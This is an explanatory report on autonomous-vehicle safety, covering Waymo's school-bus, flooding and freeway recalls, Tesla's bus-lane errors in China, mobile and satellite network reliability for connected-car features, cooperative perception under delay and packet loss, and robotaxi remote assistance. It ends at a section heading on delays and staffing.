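Waymo linked the fault to 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week that October, which gives roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a repeat of California's 25,000-mile test would have had about a 2% chance of producing a citation. Police miss many violations, but even if violations were ten times as common as citations, the test would have had only a 19% chance of including one.

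Waymo installed a correction on all affected cars by 17 November and recalled the software in December. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded six. The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would.

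The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading students. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

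In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had fixed the problem in 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it identified came after the correction. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That may reflect an improvement, but the number of citations also depends on how closely buses are monitored. The bus in the January incident carried cameras that record passing cars, and a city without them would detect fewer violations.

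### Flooded roads and closed freeways

The flood-water failure is more closely tied to local conditions. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo approached a flooded section of a 40-mile-per-hour road in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reported that two flash-flood warnings covered the area that day. Another empty car had entered high water in the city earlier that month, according to EVwire.

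Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, which were all the driverless vehicles running its software at the time. On the day of the incident, it narrowed the ODD, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. It also temporarily suspended service in San Antonio. Such restrictions are quick to apply and don't require a new model, but they depend on predicting where the water will be. When Waymo filed the recall in May, it was still developing a permanent fix.

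A similar problem followed when Waymo moved onto freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that some cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. According to NHTSA's recall notice, the software could let a car enter a closed zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on an update. The problem arose on a new type of road in cities the company already knew, which supports California's decision to treat a new road type like a new area.

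### Driver assistance and Chinese bus lanes

Driver assistance can reach a new country much faster, because the driver remains responsible. Tesla released a version of its city-driving feature in China in February 2025. The month before, Elon Musk told investors that Chinese bus lanes were among the hardest parts, since cars may use many of them only at certain hours and violations caught on camera bring automatic fines. He also said that Tesla could neither send its Chinese video abroad nor train its models in China, so it used simulation and public internet videos of Chinese roads.

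After the release, Chinese owners posted recordings of cars entering bus and bicycle lanes, and some reported several fines from a single drive. The posts show that these errors happened, but their frequency is unknown because nobody published the number of miles driven or of errors that drivers corrected in time. The errors fit the earlier evidence that a system can detect a lane but lack the local rule for using it. European countries require approval before a manufacturer sells such a feature, so their regulators can ask about local rules before drivers encounter the errors.

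### What can the crash data decide?

Waymo argues that its low crash rates support its method for clearing software and give confidence in similar results as it expands. Critics point to situations the cars are not prepared for, which keep arising in 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

The evidence supports both claims because they concern different things. The comparison is strong enough to settle the question in Waymo's favour for injury crashes on ordinary streets in five cities. The cars met many unfamiliar situations over those 271 million miles, and the total already includes any crashes that resulted.

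But an average can hide a rare and serious fault. If a new behaviour caused one injury crash every ten million miles, Waymo's overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, which is still inside its present 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.78. Few people would accept those crashes if the victims were mostly children crossing to a school bus. The rate also excludes violations without a collision.

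The comparison also excludes places where some of the failures occurred. It covers only surface streets, not the freeway construction zones, and San Antonio is not among its five cities. None of the five has much snow. London and Tokyo will be a harder test of transfer than Atlanta was, because traffic drives on the left and the signs and customs are different. Even in a city with Atlanta's human crash rate, the rule of three implies that Waymo would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it does better than human drivers.

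Counting encounters with stopped school buses would help more than further miles alone. If cameras on the buses recorded how many Waymos and human drivers met a stopped bus, and how many of each passed it, a school district could compare their violation rates within months. The five human-driven vehicles in Austin suggest that the human rate may be high, but observations at one bus stop cannot establish it. IIHS could not calculate even crash rates for other robotaxi companies, because they do not publish how many miles they drive without a human driver.

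## Which vehicle features need a network, and how reliable is it on the road?

Remote driving fails if the connection drops for a fraction of a second, while a car with a stored map may need a connection only once every few months. Mobile networks suit cars with stored maps much better than remote driving. On city streets in Copenhagen, half of all test packets sent from a car reached a server within about 20 milliseconds. On a forest road outside the city, about a quarter of the packets sent over one operator's network took more than half a second.

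### How long can each feature wait?

Functions that must act instantly usually run entirely on the vehicle. Automatic emergency braking, for example, uses the car's own sensors and computer, so losing the network signal does not affect it. The features below need a network.

| Feature | Longest tolerable interruption | What the user loses | Does anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | A fraction of a second | The remote driver's view and control | Yes, though a growing delay is less obvious than a frozen picture |
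| Cooperative perception | A fraction of a second | Sight of road users hidden from the car's own sensors | Usually not |
| Remote assistance | Seconds to minutes | Advice or permission, so the car waits | Passengers notice the wait, but perhaps not the cause |
| Hazard warnings | Seconds to minutes | Notice of ice, a crash or a queue ahead | Usually not |
| Emergency call | None at the moment of a crash | Automatic contact with the emergency services | Often only when the call fails |
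| Hands-free driving on mapped roads | Months for the map, much less for live positioning | Hands-free steering | Yes, through a message |
| Intelligent speed assistance | Months for its map | The right limit where the camera misses a sign | Usually not |
| Software updates | Days to months | Corrections of known faults | Sometimes |

Network failures are more troubling when the driver doesn't notice them. A driver who receives no hazard warning cannot tell whether the road is clear or the connection is down. A late warning can be as useless as none. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *An Evidence-Based Decision Framework for Retiring Roadside Traveler Information Infrastructure*, give the example of Maryland's Bay Bridge, where a phone alert has to reach drivers before the last exit that offers a practical detour.

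### Hands-free driving on mapped roads

General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways, as long as they keep watching the road. The car stores the map, so it stays available during short gaps in coverage. But Super Cruise also uses a data connection for precise real-time positioning, according to the *Super Cruise* Q&A page from OnStar, GM's connected-services brand. Chevrolet tells owners that the message "Super Cruise Unavailable" can appear when the system loses its connection, and the driver then has to steer.

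Ford gives its maps an expiry date. A service bulletin, *Ford TSB #22P08*, warned dealers that the maps in some 2021 and 2022 vehicles would expire on 14 March 2022, after which hands-free driving would stop working. Unsold vehicles on dealers' lots or still in transport mode could not download the replacement maps. The expiry date deprived some buyers of a feature they had paid for, but it also kept the cars from steering by an old map without anyone knowing.

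Poor coverage is unlikely to stop these updates. OnStar sends new Super Cruise maps every quarter, and a General Motors bulletin says an update normally takes about an hour. Most cars will have a good signal for an hour at some point in three months. Account and settings problems are less obvious. General Motors' *Super Cruise Unavailable* (2025) traces one fault in two Cadillac models to the car's radio unit, which turned off the Wi-Fi hotspot when the owner's data plan expired. The map module could then no longer download updates, and the driver saw the message "no road information", with little reason to suspect the data plan. Ford told dealers in 2022 that BlueCruise would not work until the owner had activated the car's connected services.

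Super Cruise needs a network connection to call for help when a driver stops responding. If the driver ignores repeated alerts, the car stops in its lane and connects to an emergency adviser, according to a Cadillac guide for the 2024 Lyriq. Without a signal, the car might still stop, but the adviser would not know that it was in a traffic lane with an unresponsive driver.

### Speed limits from signs and maps

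Intelligent speed assistance warns drivers who exceed the limit, or makes the accelerator pedal push back. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, all new cars sold in the EU have needed it since July 2024. The car can get the limit by reading road signs with a camera, from map data, or from both. The camera can read temporary signs that aren't on any map, and the map can supply a limit where no sign is in view.

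Without a connection, the speed-limit feature keeps using its stored map, which gradually goes out of date. Suppose a town lowers a limit from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour, and a parked van hides the new sign from the camera. A car with last year's map still displays 50 and does not warn a driver doing 45. Nothing on the dashboard shows that the information is old. Cars may need an up-to-date map most when abroad, because their cameras are more likely to misread the signs there.

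### A call that has to work once

After a serious crash, the European eCall system automatically dials the emergency number 112, opens a voice line and sends the car's location. EU law has required eCall in new car models since 2018. The system may never need a connection in the car's lifetime, but if it does, it needs one wherever and whenever the crash happens.

The original version of eCall works only over 2G and 3G networks, which operators are closing. According to the European Commission's *EU study informs of eCall service gaps as 2G/3G networks shut down* (2026), an estimated 64 million vehicles could lose eCall unless governments intervene. The study predicts that retrofit kits will not be available before 2030 and recommends that each country keep at least one of the older networks running until then. In Germany, where operators closed 3G in 2021, Telekom plans to end 2G in June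 2028. Vodafone plans to end general 2G service that September but will keep the network open for eCall and other critical uses until 2030, according to Euro Security's *NG eCall*.

Newer cars use 4G and 5G instead. The British government's guidance, *Next Generation eCall in cars and light commercial vehicles* (2026), warns that the new system may not work in some of these cars before 31 March 2027. It tells drivers to use a mobile phone or a roadside SOS phone in an emergency.

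EU rules require a car to warn its occupants if a critical fault would prevent an eCall. The owner of an older car may see no warning if the network it uses has been shut down, because the shutdown is not a fault in the car.

### Four ways a connection can fail

- **No coverage.** The car receives no usable signal.
- **High delay.** Data arrive too late. In Luxembourg, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured an average of about 500 milliseconds between turning a remote steering wheel and seeing the result on screen. A car doing 50 kilometres an hour travels 7 metres in that time. Up to 60% of the delay came before the car's own wheel moved, and some of that was processing and mechanical delay that a faster network would not remove.
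- **Low capacity.** The link works but cannot carry all the data. Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, needed 277 megabits a second to stream one 64-beam lidar. The three 5G networks they tested in Minneapolis carried an average of 47 to 78 from a moving car.
- **Server failure.** The signal is strong, but the company's computers do not respond. No coverage map can show this fault, and it can affect every car in a fleet at once.

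Coverage figures don't always show the second and third faults. On the forest road near Copenhagen, the weaker of two mobile operators delivered some data from the car in 99.9% of one-second intervals, but more than 4 megabits a second, roughly enough for one good video stream, in only 52.5%. A coverage map could fairly show that road as covered, and a short text message would probably get through, but video sent to a remote assistant would often stall.

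### What drive tests found

The newest measurements come from Maryland, where Chen and colleagues drove four routes in late 2025 with a phone on each of three carriers. They combined signal strength, quality and noise into a score from 0 to 100, and treated anything below 30 as weak. T-Mobile scored at least 30 in 73.1% of the places compared, Verizon in 57.1% and AT&T in 54.0%. All three were weak in 7.2% of places overall and in 12.1% on the mountainous western route.

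The ranking of carriers changed from road to road. Verizon had the best average score on the route around the upper Chesapeake Bay, but its score was below 10 in 57% of measurements on the western route, so a statewide average would mislead a driver on either road.

A weak score does not mean an outage, however. In follow-up tests in 2026, all 432 text and WhatsApp messages with surviving records arrived, and the team reported that each took less than five seconds. Some test sites were near places where the earlier drive had recorded signals weak enough to score zero. The Maryland scores are therefore of little use for predicting whether a short warning would arrive, but more useful for predicting where video would struggle.

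In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026) sent the same video packets from a car in Modena, Italy, over 5G and over short-range radio to roadside units. They report that roadside radio was faster for 96.7% of the packets compared, but their printed formula for the comparison implies the reverse, so it is uncertain which was faster. The test showed more clearly that the roadside link dropped when the car left the units' range, while 5G kept the video going.

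*Towards Reliable Connectivity* (Ramírez-Arroyo, Peñaherrera-Pulla and Mogensen, 2025) provides the most complete measurements of delay. Two cars drove together through Copenhagen, its suburbs and a forest while sending a packet every 2 milliseconds over each network. For each share of packets, the table shows the time, in milliseconds, within which they travelled from car to server.

| Road | Network | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
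|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Operator A | 17 | 40 | 137 | 298 |
| City | Operator B | 22 | 29 | 131 | 245 |
| City | Starlink | 43 | over 500 | over 500 | over 500 |
| Suburb | Operator A | 15 | 20 | 28 | 82 |
| Suburb | Operator B | 24 | 33 | 212 | 270 |
| Suburb | Starlink | 32 | 58 | over 500 | over 500 |
| Forest | Operator A | 21 | 148 | over 500 | over 500 |
| Forest | Operator B | 33 | over 500 | over 500 | over 500 |
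| Forest | Starlink | 376 | over 500 | over 500 | over 500 |

The median delay for each of the two mobile operators is nearly the same in the city and the forest, but the slowest packets, which matter most to a remote driver, take longer in the forest. Part of this delay arose because the test sent 5 megabits a second over a link that could not always carry that much, so a feature that sends less data should have shorter delays there.

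Late data also tend to arrive in bunches. In Minneapolis, Fezeu and colleagues streamed compressed video from one front camera, and 0.487% of frames took longer than 100 milliseconds, the limit an industry group recommends. At 30 frames a second, that is about 526 late frames an hour, which would cause brief stutters if they were spread out but 17.5 seconds of late video if they came in a row. When the researchers streamed video from three cameras, a fall in capacity raised the delay from 0.1 to 4 seconds, and such episodes could last more than 30 seconds.

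Tunnels and borders can cause more abrupt losses. A tunnel blocks satellite signals, and mobile signals too unless an operator has installed antennas inside. At a border, a car's modem has to leave one country's network and register on another, which can break the connection even where both signals are strong. The Maryland, Copenhagen and Minneapolis tests crossed no national border, so their results do not include these breaks.

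### What does 99% coverage mean?

Suppose a network covers 99% of a 100-kilometre route, leaving 1 kilometre without a signal. If that kilometre is split into 200 gaps of 5 metres, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour crosses each gap in 0.18 seconds. A remote driver might see the picture stutter, and a remote assistant would probably notice nothing. If the kilometre is a single gap, the car takes 36 seconds to cross it. Remote driving would be impossible during that time, and a hazard warning could arrive after the car had reached the hazard. In a traffic jam moving at 5 kilometres an hour, crossing the same gap would take 12 minutes.

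How the gaps are arranged makes little difference to eCall. If crashes are equally likely everywhere on the route, a crash has a 1% chance of happening where there is no signal in both cases. An emergency call can also use any operator's compatible network, whereas a car's data plan may be tied to one operator.

Coverage figures also depend on how "covered" is defined. According to the *Connected Nations update* (2026) from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, 96% of the United Kingdom's land area had good 4G coverage from at least one operator in January 2026, and 84% had it from all operators. In Ofcom's *Map Your Mobile*, which used predictions from March 2025 and a stricter threshold suited to streaming, the figures were 88% and 51%. Both sets of figures are predictions for land area, and coverage on roads may be better or worse.

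### Which remedies work?

**Using several carriers** helps when their gaps fall in different places. If the three carriers' weak spots in Maryland were independent, all three would be weak in 5.3% of places (0.269 × 0.429 × 0.460). The measured figure was 7.2%, so the gaps overlap somewhat more than chance would predict, but this is still far below the best single carrier's 26.9%. In Copenhagen, sending every packet over both mobile networks would have kept 99% of city packets within 30 milliseconds, compared with more than 130 on either network alone. In the forest, the slowest 1% would still have taken more than half a second. Ramírez-Arroyo and colleagues calculated these delays from simultaneous recordings. A car using this method would send twice as much data.

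**Satellite links** cover areas without mobile masts but need a clear view of the sky. *Demystifying Starlink Network Performance under Vehicular Mobility with Dynamic Beam Switching* (Zhao, Baude and colleagues, 2026) describes how bridges, highway signs and trees interrupted the link during a drive of about 500 kilometres in the American Midwest. The terminal can switch to another satellite, but sometimes has to search the sky before it reconnects. Turning at a junction in Copenhagen cut one OneWeb connection for more than 20 seconds. *Starlink in Northern Europe* (2025) reviews earlier drive tests in the United States and Sweden, which found that Starlink performed better than mobile networks on average but dropped out more often.

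A second satellite network helps only if the same obstacle does not block both. In the city, Starlink failed to deliver data to the car within half a second 12% of the time, and OneWeb 19%. Both failed together about 2% of the time, close to the 2.3% expected if their failures were independent. In the forest, Starlink failed 49% of the time and OneWeb 56%. Both failed together 40% of the time, rather than the 27% expected from independent failures, because the trees blocked the whole sky. Combining Starlink with Operator A worked better there, and 99% of packets from the car arrived within 423 milliseconds. No other pairing tested in the forest delivered 99% of packets within half a second, but even this one would still be too slow for remote driving.

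**Stored data** remain available during all four faults, including a server failure, which an extra carrier or satellite cannot fix. Storage suits information that changes slowly. A highway map might remain usable for three months, while a report of a queue should expire within minutes, and live video cannot be stored in advance. The expiry date should depend on how quickly the information goes out of date, and the car should tell the driver when the data expire. Ford's bulletin shows that the maker also has to ensure that cars can download replacement data before then.

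**Planning routes by predicted coverage** can help a car avoid a long gap or download what it needs before entering one. The planner needs predictions for the car's own carrier, and should compare routes by how many seconds the car would spend in the longest gap at the expected speed. For remote driving, a slightly longer road with brief gaps may be better than a shorter one with a continuous kilometre without signal. Signal predictions don't account for how many other people will be using the network, so a car still needs a safe response if the link fails on a road that the map shows as covered.

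## What happens to shared perception when messages are late or lost?

Cooperative perception lets a car detect road users that its own sensors cannot see, but when a message arrives late, moving objects appear in the wrong place. In one test on recorded traffic, a delay of 0.9 seconds reduced a shared detector's accuracy by more than a quarter. With enough delay, message loss or position error, some methods perform worse than a car using only its own sensors. Most connected cars on the road avoid much of this problem because they send only their own position and simple warnings.

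### Three things to send

Suppose a child is about to step out from behind a parked van. The approaching car's lidar cannot see through the van, but a lidar on a traffic-light pole may have a clear view. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, describe three things that the roadside unit could send:

- **Raw data**, such as lidar points. These keep all the detail, so the car might detect an object that neither partner could detect alone.
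- **Learned features** for each cell of an overhead grid. The car combines them with its own features before it looks for objects.
- **Finished detections**. If the sender's detector missed the child, these will not help.

*LR-V2X* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives message sizes for DAIR-V2X, a Chinese dataset that pairs a car with roadside sensors. The table also shows how long each message would take to send at 1.6 megabits a second. That rate comes from *CooperScene*'s measurements of commercial C-V2X radios, which link vehicles and roadside units directly (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026).

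| Content | Size per frame | Sending time |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | about 1 MB | 5 s |
| Uncompressed features | 8 MB | 40 s |
| Compressed features | 128 KB | 0.6 s |
| Up to 150 detections | at most 5.4 KB | 0.03 s |

Uncompressed features take up more space than the raw points because the grid stores many numbers for every cell, including empty ones.

Small messages can still be vulnerable to delays and position errors. *V2X-ViT* (2022) tested all three in simulation, with a delay of 100 milliseconds and typical errors of 20 centimetres in position and 0.2 degrees in heading. The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 100.

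| What the car uses | Perfect link and positions | Delay and position error |
|---|---|---|
| Own sensors only | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| Shared detections | 62.0 | 30.7 |
| Shared raw data | 71.0 | 38.4 |
| Shared features (V2X-ViT) | 71.2 | 61.4 |

Sharing detections or raw data became worse than sharing nothing. V2X-ViT performed better partly because it takes the delay as an input and was trained on data with delays and position errors. The system that shared detections merged overlapping boxes without estimating how far each object had moved.

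### How far a car moves in 100 milliseconds

A car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 1.5 metres during a 100-millisecond delay. If its box is 4.5 metres long, the old and new boxes overlap for 3 metres and together cover 6, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 0.5. The detection fails at the usual threshold of 0.7, even if the sender measured the car perfectly.

For a box of length L that has moved forward by a distance s,

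IoU = (L − s)/(L + s)

The IoU falls to 0.7 once the 4.5-metre car has moved 0.79 metres, which takes 53 milliseconds at this speed. Pedestrians are slower but also smaller. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves only 15 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, but that cuts the IoU of a 60-centimetre box to 0.6.

After 0.9 seconds, the other car has moved 13.5 metres, and the box marking its old position no longer overlaps the box marking its current one. The receiving car may then detect a "ghost" at the old position and miss the actual car.

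### Correcting for the delay

A time stamp tells the receiving car how old a message is. The car can first correct for its own movement and the sender's, which puts stationary objects in the right place. For a moving object, it can add the distance travelled since the measurement:

current position ≈ old position + velocity × age of message

This works well for short delays. If the other car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the formula puts it only 3 centimetres too far ahead after 0.1 seconds. The error grows with the square of the delay, reaching 75 centimetres after 0.5 seconds and 2.4 metres after 0.9. The formula similarly misplaces a car that turns or a pedestrian who suddenly stops. It also needs a reliable velocity, which a single sighting may not provide.

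The partners' clocks must also be synchronised. According to Wu and colleagues, DAIR-V2X and two other real-world datasets have timing errors of 30 to 50 milliseconds between partners. For a car moving at 15 metres per second, a 50-millisecond error shifts its apparent position by 75 centimetres, almost all of the 79-centimetre margin.

Learned features have no explicit velocity, so the network has to predict how the features themselves will change. *Latency-Aware Collaborative Perception* (Lei, Ren and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method, SyncNet, which estimates a partner's current features from several earlier messages. In simulation, as delays grew, an uncorrected system eventually performed worse than a car working alone, while SyncNet still outperformed the lone car with delays of up to two seconds.

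Predictions are harder to use on real data. In *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception*, Yazgan, Abouelazm and Zöllner (2026) tested several corrections on DAIR-V2X with an average delay of 300 milliseconds. Correcting only for the partners' own movement gave an AP of 62.2. Moving features along tracks estimated by the detector raised this to 63.1, while using tracks from human labels raised it to 64.5. Errors in the estimated tracks therefore eliminated more than half of the possible gain.

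The proposed method starts from the simple correction and makes limited changes near likely objects. Its score fell from 66.4 without delay to 64.0 with a 300-millisecond delay and 63.5 with a 500-millisecond delay. A rival method that aligns features more directly scored 66.9 without delay but fell to 61.1 at 500 milliseconds.

These losses look small for such long delays, probably because much of the traffic was slow or stationary. In the CooperScene test recordings described below, nearly three quarters of the labelled objects were moving slower than 2 metres per second. Average scores can therefore hide large errors on fast cars, for which timing matters most.

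### What a real radio can carry

Many studies apply the same delay to every method, but on a real link, larger messages take longer. For CooperScene, Wu and colleagues drove three cars past a roadside unit and recorded lidar data along with the speed of the C-V2X link. They compared methods over an unlimited link and over the measured one. The table gives mean AP at a threshold of 0.5 when a car receives data from all three partners.

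| Method | Data per frame | Arrival time | Unlimited link | Measured radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30 MB | 107 s | 75 | 23 |
| CoBEVT | 1.5 MB | 12.4 s | 75 | 50 |
| ERMVP | 1.04 MB | 5.2 s | 81 | 56 |
| CoSDH | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 73 | 61 |

Although CoSDH was the least accurate of the four on the unlimited link, it was the most accurate on the real one because it sent the least data. V2VNet did no better than single cars, which scored between 18 and 24 depending on the car and detector. V2VNet's score rose to 33 when the roadside unit was its only partner, because each extra partner added data to an already overloaded link.

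Vehicles can save data by sending only the important parts. *Where2comm* (2022) selects the areas where the sender is confident that it has found an object. *Fresh, Not Full* (Yang, Xu and Yang, 2026) tested this idea by replaying the CooperScene recordings with CoSDH. A delay of eight frames, or 0.8 seconds, lowered AP at the 0.7 threshold from 23.8 to 17.0. In a separate set of recordings, one frame of delay caused about half of the loss.

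The researchers then added a small stream of fresh features to the late messages. Sending features from the areas with the highest detection confidence recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Sending them from the areas that had changed most recovered about 80%, with 6% of the data in a full message. High-confidence areas may contain objects such as parked cars, which the late message already shows in the right place.

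To know what has changed, the sender keeps an exact copy of what the receiver holds. The full method also runs the same motion prediction at both ends, and the receiver uses a prediction only where the sender has checked it against its latest data. When the receiver used unchecked predictions, AP fell by 6.7 points even though the average feature error halved. With the full method, false detections in places that vehicles had just left dropped from 9,899 to 664, close to the 467 with no delay.

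The method is not ready for a car. Choosing what to send took 126 milliseconds, longer than the 100 milliseconds between frames. The researchers also counted only the selected cells when measuring the data sent, although CoSDH's decoder needs the neighbouring cells too. Including them would make the fresh stream in the 80% test about six times larger, too much for the radio to deliver within one frame.

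### Lost packets and broken links

When a packet is lost, part of the shared features is missing. *Learning for Vehicle-to-Vehicle Cooperative Perception under Lossy Communication* (2022) describes itself as the first study of this problem. A survey, *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving* (2023), reports that lossy communication reduced Where2comm's score by 37.2% on simulated data and by 18.9% on DAIR-V2X.

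Yang, Bu and colleagues trained several methods with complete messages, then randomly removed 90% of the transmitted features. The table gives mean AP on DAIR-V2X.

| Method | Message size before loss | IoU threshold 0.5 | IoU threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own sensors only | 0 | 59.3 | 49.7 |
| F-Cooper | 8 MB | 65.9 | 52.9 |
| CoBEVT | 8 MB | 63.6 | 44.5 |
| CodeFilling | 128 KB | 60.9 | 50.6 |
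| GenComm (reimplemented) | 128 KB | 43.2 | 23.3 |
| LR-V2X | 128 KB | 66.9 | 53.4 |

GenComm did much worse than a car working alone, and CoBEVT did worse at the stricter threshold. The baseline for a car working alone is somewhat uncertain, because the paper lists the same scores at each distance for that car and for one that receives detections. GenComm's deficit is too large for this uncertainty to matter much.

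F-Cooper kept working despite the loss partly because its messages are so large. Each is 8 megabytes, and a tenth of that is still more than six times the size of a complete 128-kilobyte message. But the test did not account for delay, and the CooperScene radio would need about 40 seconds to send 8 megabytes.

LR-V2X fills the gaps left by lost packets by spreading the features that did arrive into them, then refines the result using the receiving car's own view. It still lost more than half of the benefit that sharing gave it without packet loss, when it scored 76.2 at the 0.5 threshold. The car's own view also helps least behind an obstacle that blocks its sensors, which is where sharing matters most.

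If the link fails completely, a car has only old messages to work with. *Interruption-Aware Cooperative Perception for V2X Communication-Aided Autonomous Driving* (2023) uses them to predict the missing information. Averaged over different packet loss rates, it reports gains over a car sensing alone of up to 14.06% on simulated data and 12.07% on DAIR-V2X.

Such predictions should expire. The car can then return to its own sensors, but its planner needs to mark the area behind the van as unknown rather than empty, and slow the car if necessary, because the child may still be there after disappearing from the shared data.

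Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of cooperative error, in which sharing either fails to correct a car's mistake or makes a correct detection wrong. In either case, the shared result can miss an object, misplace it or add one that does not exist. In their driving simulations, more cooperative errors could lead to more traffic violations, and communication interference made the systems unreliable.

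### When partners do not match

Even a prompt and complete message is useless if the receiving car cannot interpret it. Two neural networks may both represent a truck accurately but use different patterns of numbers for it. Different sensors, network designs or training data can cause this mismatch. *Breaking Data Silos* (2024) examined partners whose networks were trained on different private data.

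Models trained separately can produce incompatible features even when they share an architecture and dataset. *HyDRA* (Song, Kang and Ahn, 2026) combined a car with one partner trained jointly with it and two trained separately, all with the same architecture and dataset. Merging all their features gave an average precision (AP) of 36.4 at the 0.5 threshold, compared with 41.3 for sharing only detections. A lone car scored 38.5 in the paper's other main experiment, so merging incompatible features probably made perception worse than not sharing at all. At the 0.7 threshold, however, merging features still beat the lone car.

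HyDRA checks each partner before using its features. The receiving car runs the features through its own detector and compares the resulting boxes with those the partner sent. If the boxes agree, it merges the features; otherwise, it uses only the partner's boxes. This raised average precision at the 0.7 threshold to 30.6, from 24.5 when cars shared only detections. The partners' models had been trained separately from the receiving car's and also without cooperation, so the experiment does not show which difference caused the mismatch.

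Accurate positioning matters more when using only boxes. A heading error of 1 degree misplaces an object 50 metres away by 87 centimetres. Song and colleagues correct such errors by aligning objects that both partners have detected. In a test with different architectures and typical errors of 40 centimetres in position and 0.4 degrees in heading, HyDRA's AP at the 0.7 threshold fell from 33.5 to 21.6, only slightly above the lone car's 18.4. With an earlier alignment method, it fell to 13.4.

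Cooperative detectors also make more errors in unfamiliar places. *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025) reports that they lost 14.0 points of mean AP at junctions they had not trained on, although all the junctions were in the German city of Ingolstadt. A foreign car could therefore face both unfamiliar roads and partners whose features it cannot read. *V2X-DG* (2025) trains for unseen conditions, but that alone does not give different manufacturers a common feature format.

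### What connected cars send today

The vehicle-to-everything services in ordinary use are much simpler and would not reveal a child behind a van. A European car with a suitable radio broadcasts its position, speed and heading up to ten times a second, along with occasional hazard warnings. The American basic safety message does a similar job, and some traffic lights broadcast their current phase.

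Deployment differs by region:

- **Europe:** Volkswagen made a short-range radio standard on the Golf that it launched in 2019. Road operators in countries including Germany and Austria use compatible equipment to warn of roadworks.
- **Japan:** Toyota introduced its ITS Connect service in 2015. At equipped junctions, roadside sensors can warn a driver who is turning right about oncoming vehicles and pedestrians, a basic form of cooperative perception.
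- **China:** Several manufacturers have sold cars with C-V2X, and in 2024 the government selected 20 pilot cities or city groups for connected roads and vehicles.
- **United States:** Regulators adopted final rules for C-V2X in November 2024, after years in which deployment had consisted mainly of state and city projects.

The collective perception message, a standard format for sharing detected objects, is probably the most practical next step. *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (2026) explains that these messages also carry security data, including a 231-byte certificate once a second. *VALISENS* (2025) found that reporting 81 objects ten times a second at a test site in Dresden required only 33 kilobytes a second. Messages took at most 5 milliseconds to arrive, and a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 7.5 centimetres in that time.

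That figure covers only transmission. A sensor that scans ten times a second can supply data that are already 100 milliseconds old before the detector processes them. The receiving car therefore needs each object's velocity and the time of measurement, however fast the radio is.

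## What happens when driverless vehicles cannot get remote help?

A driverless car can fail to get remote help because its connection is down or because the staff who would answer are busy. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars waited at dark traffic signals for replies, and a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo blames a backlog of requests. Waiting for advice is cautious for one car, but hundreds of cars waiting at once can block streets across a city.

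### How a car asks for help

Seven American companies described their remote assistance in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares its specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. A request typically goes through four steps:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure or an object that sets off a run-time alarm. It sends a question, sometimes with a plan for approval.
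2. Software assigns the question to a free member of staff with the right training.
3. That person looks at the car's surroundings through its cameras and other sensors, then answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect, and follows, delays or rejects it.

Motional gives the example of a blocked pick-up area, where an agent might suggest two lane changes to get around the queue. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles. That share has dropped to about 6% as its cars have improved at changing lanes.

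Waymo also says in its letter that its agents do not watch cars continuously, and that a car that sends them a question usually resolves it before they reply. Some requests are unrelated to driving, such as a check that the cabin is clean.

Of the seven companies, only Tesla reports allowing remote driving, in which a person controls the car directly. As a last resort, its staff can take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo's staff can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 they had done so only in training.

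Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, rejects the industry's distinction in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and its assistant are safe together. The Austin school-bus incident supports the second point, because an assistant's wrong answer led the Waymo to drive on even though nobody was steering it remotely. A car can reject a path that would hit something it has detected, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a question that its own software could not answer confidently.

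### Delays and staffing

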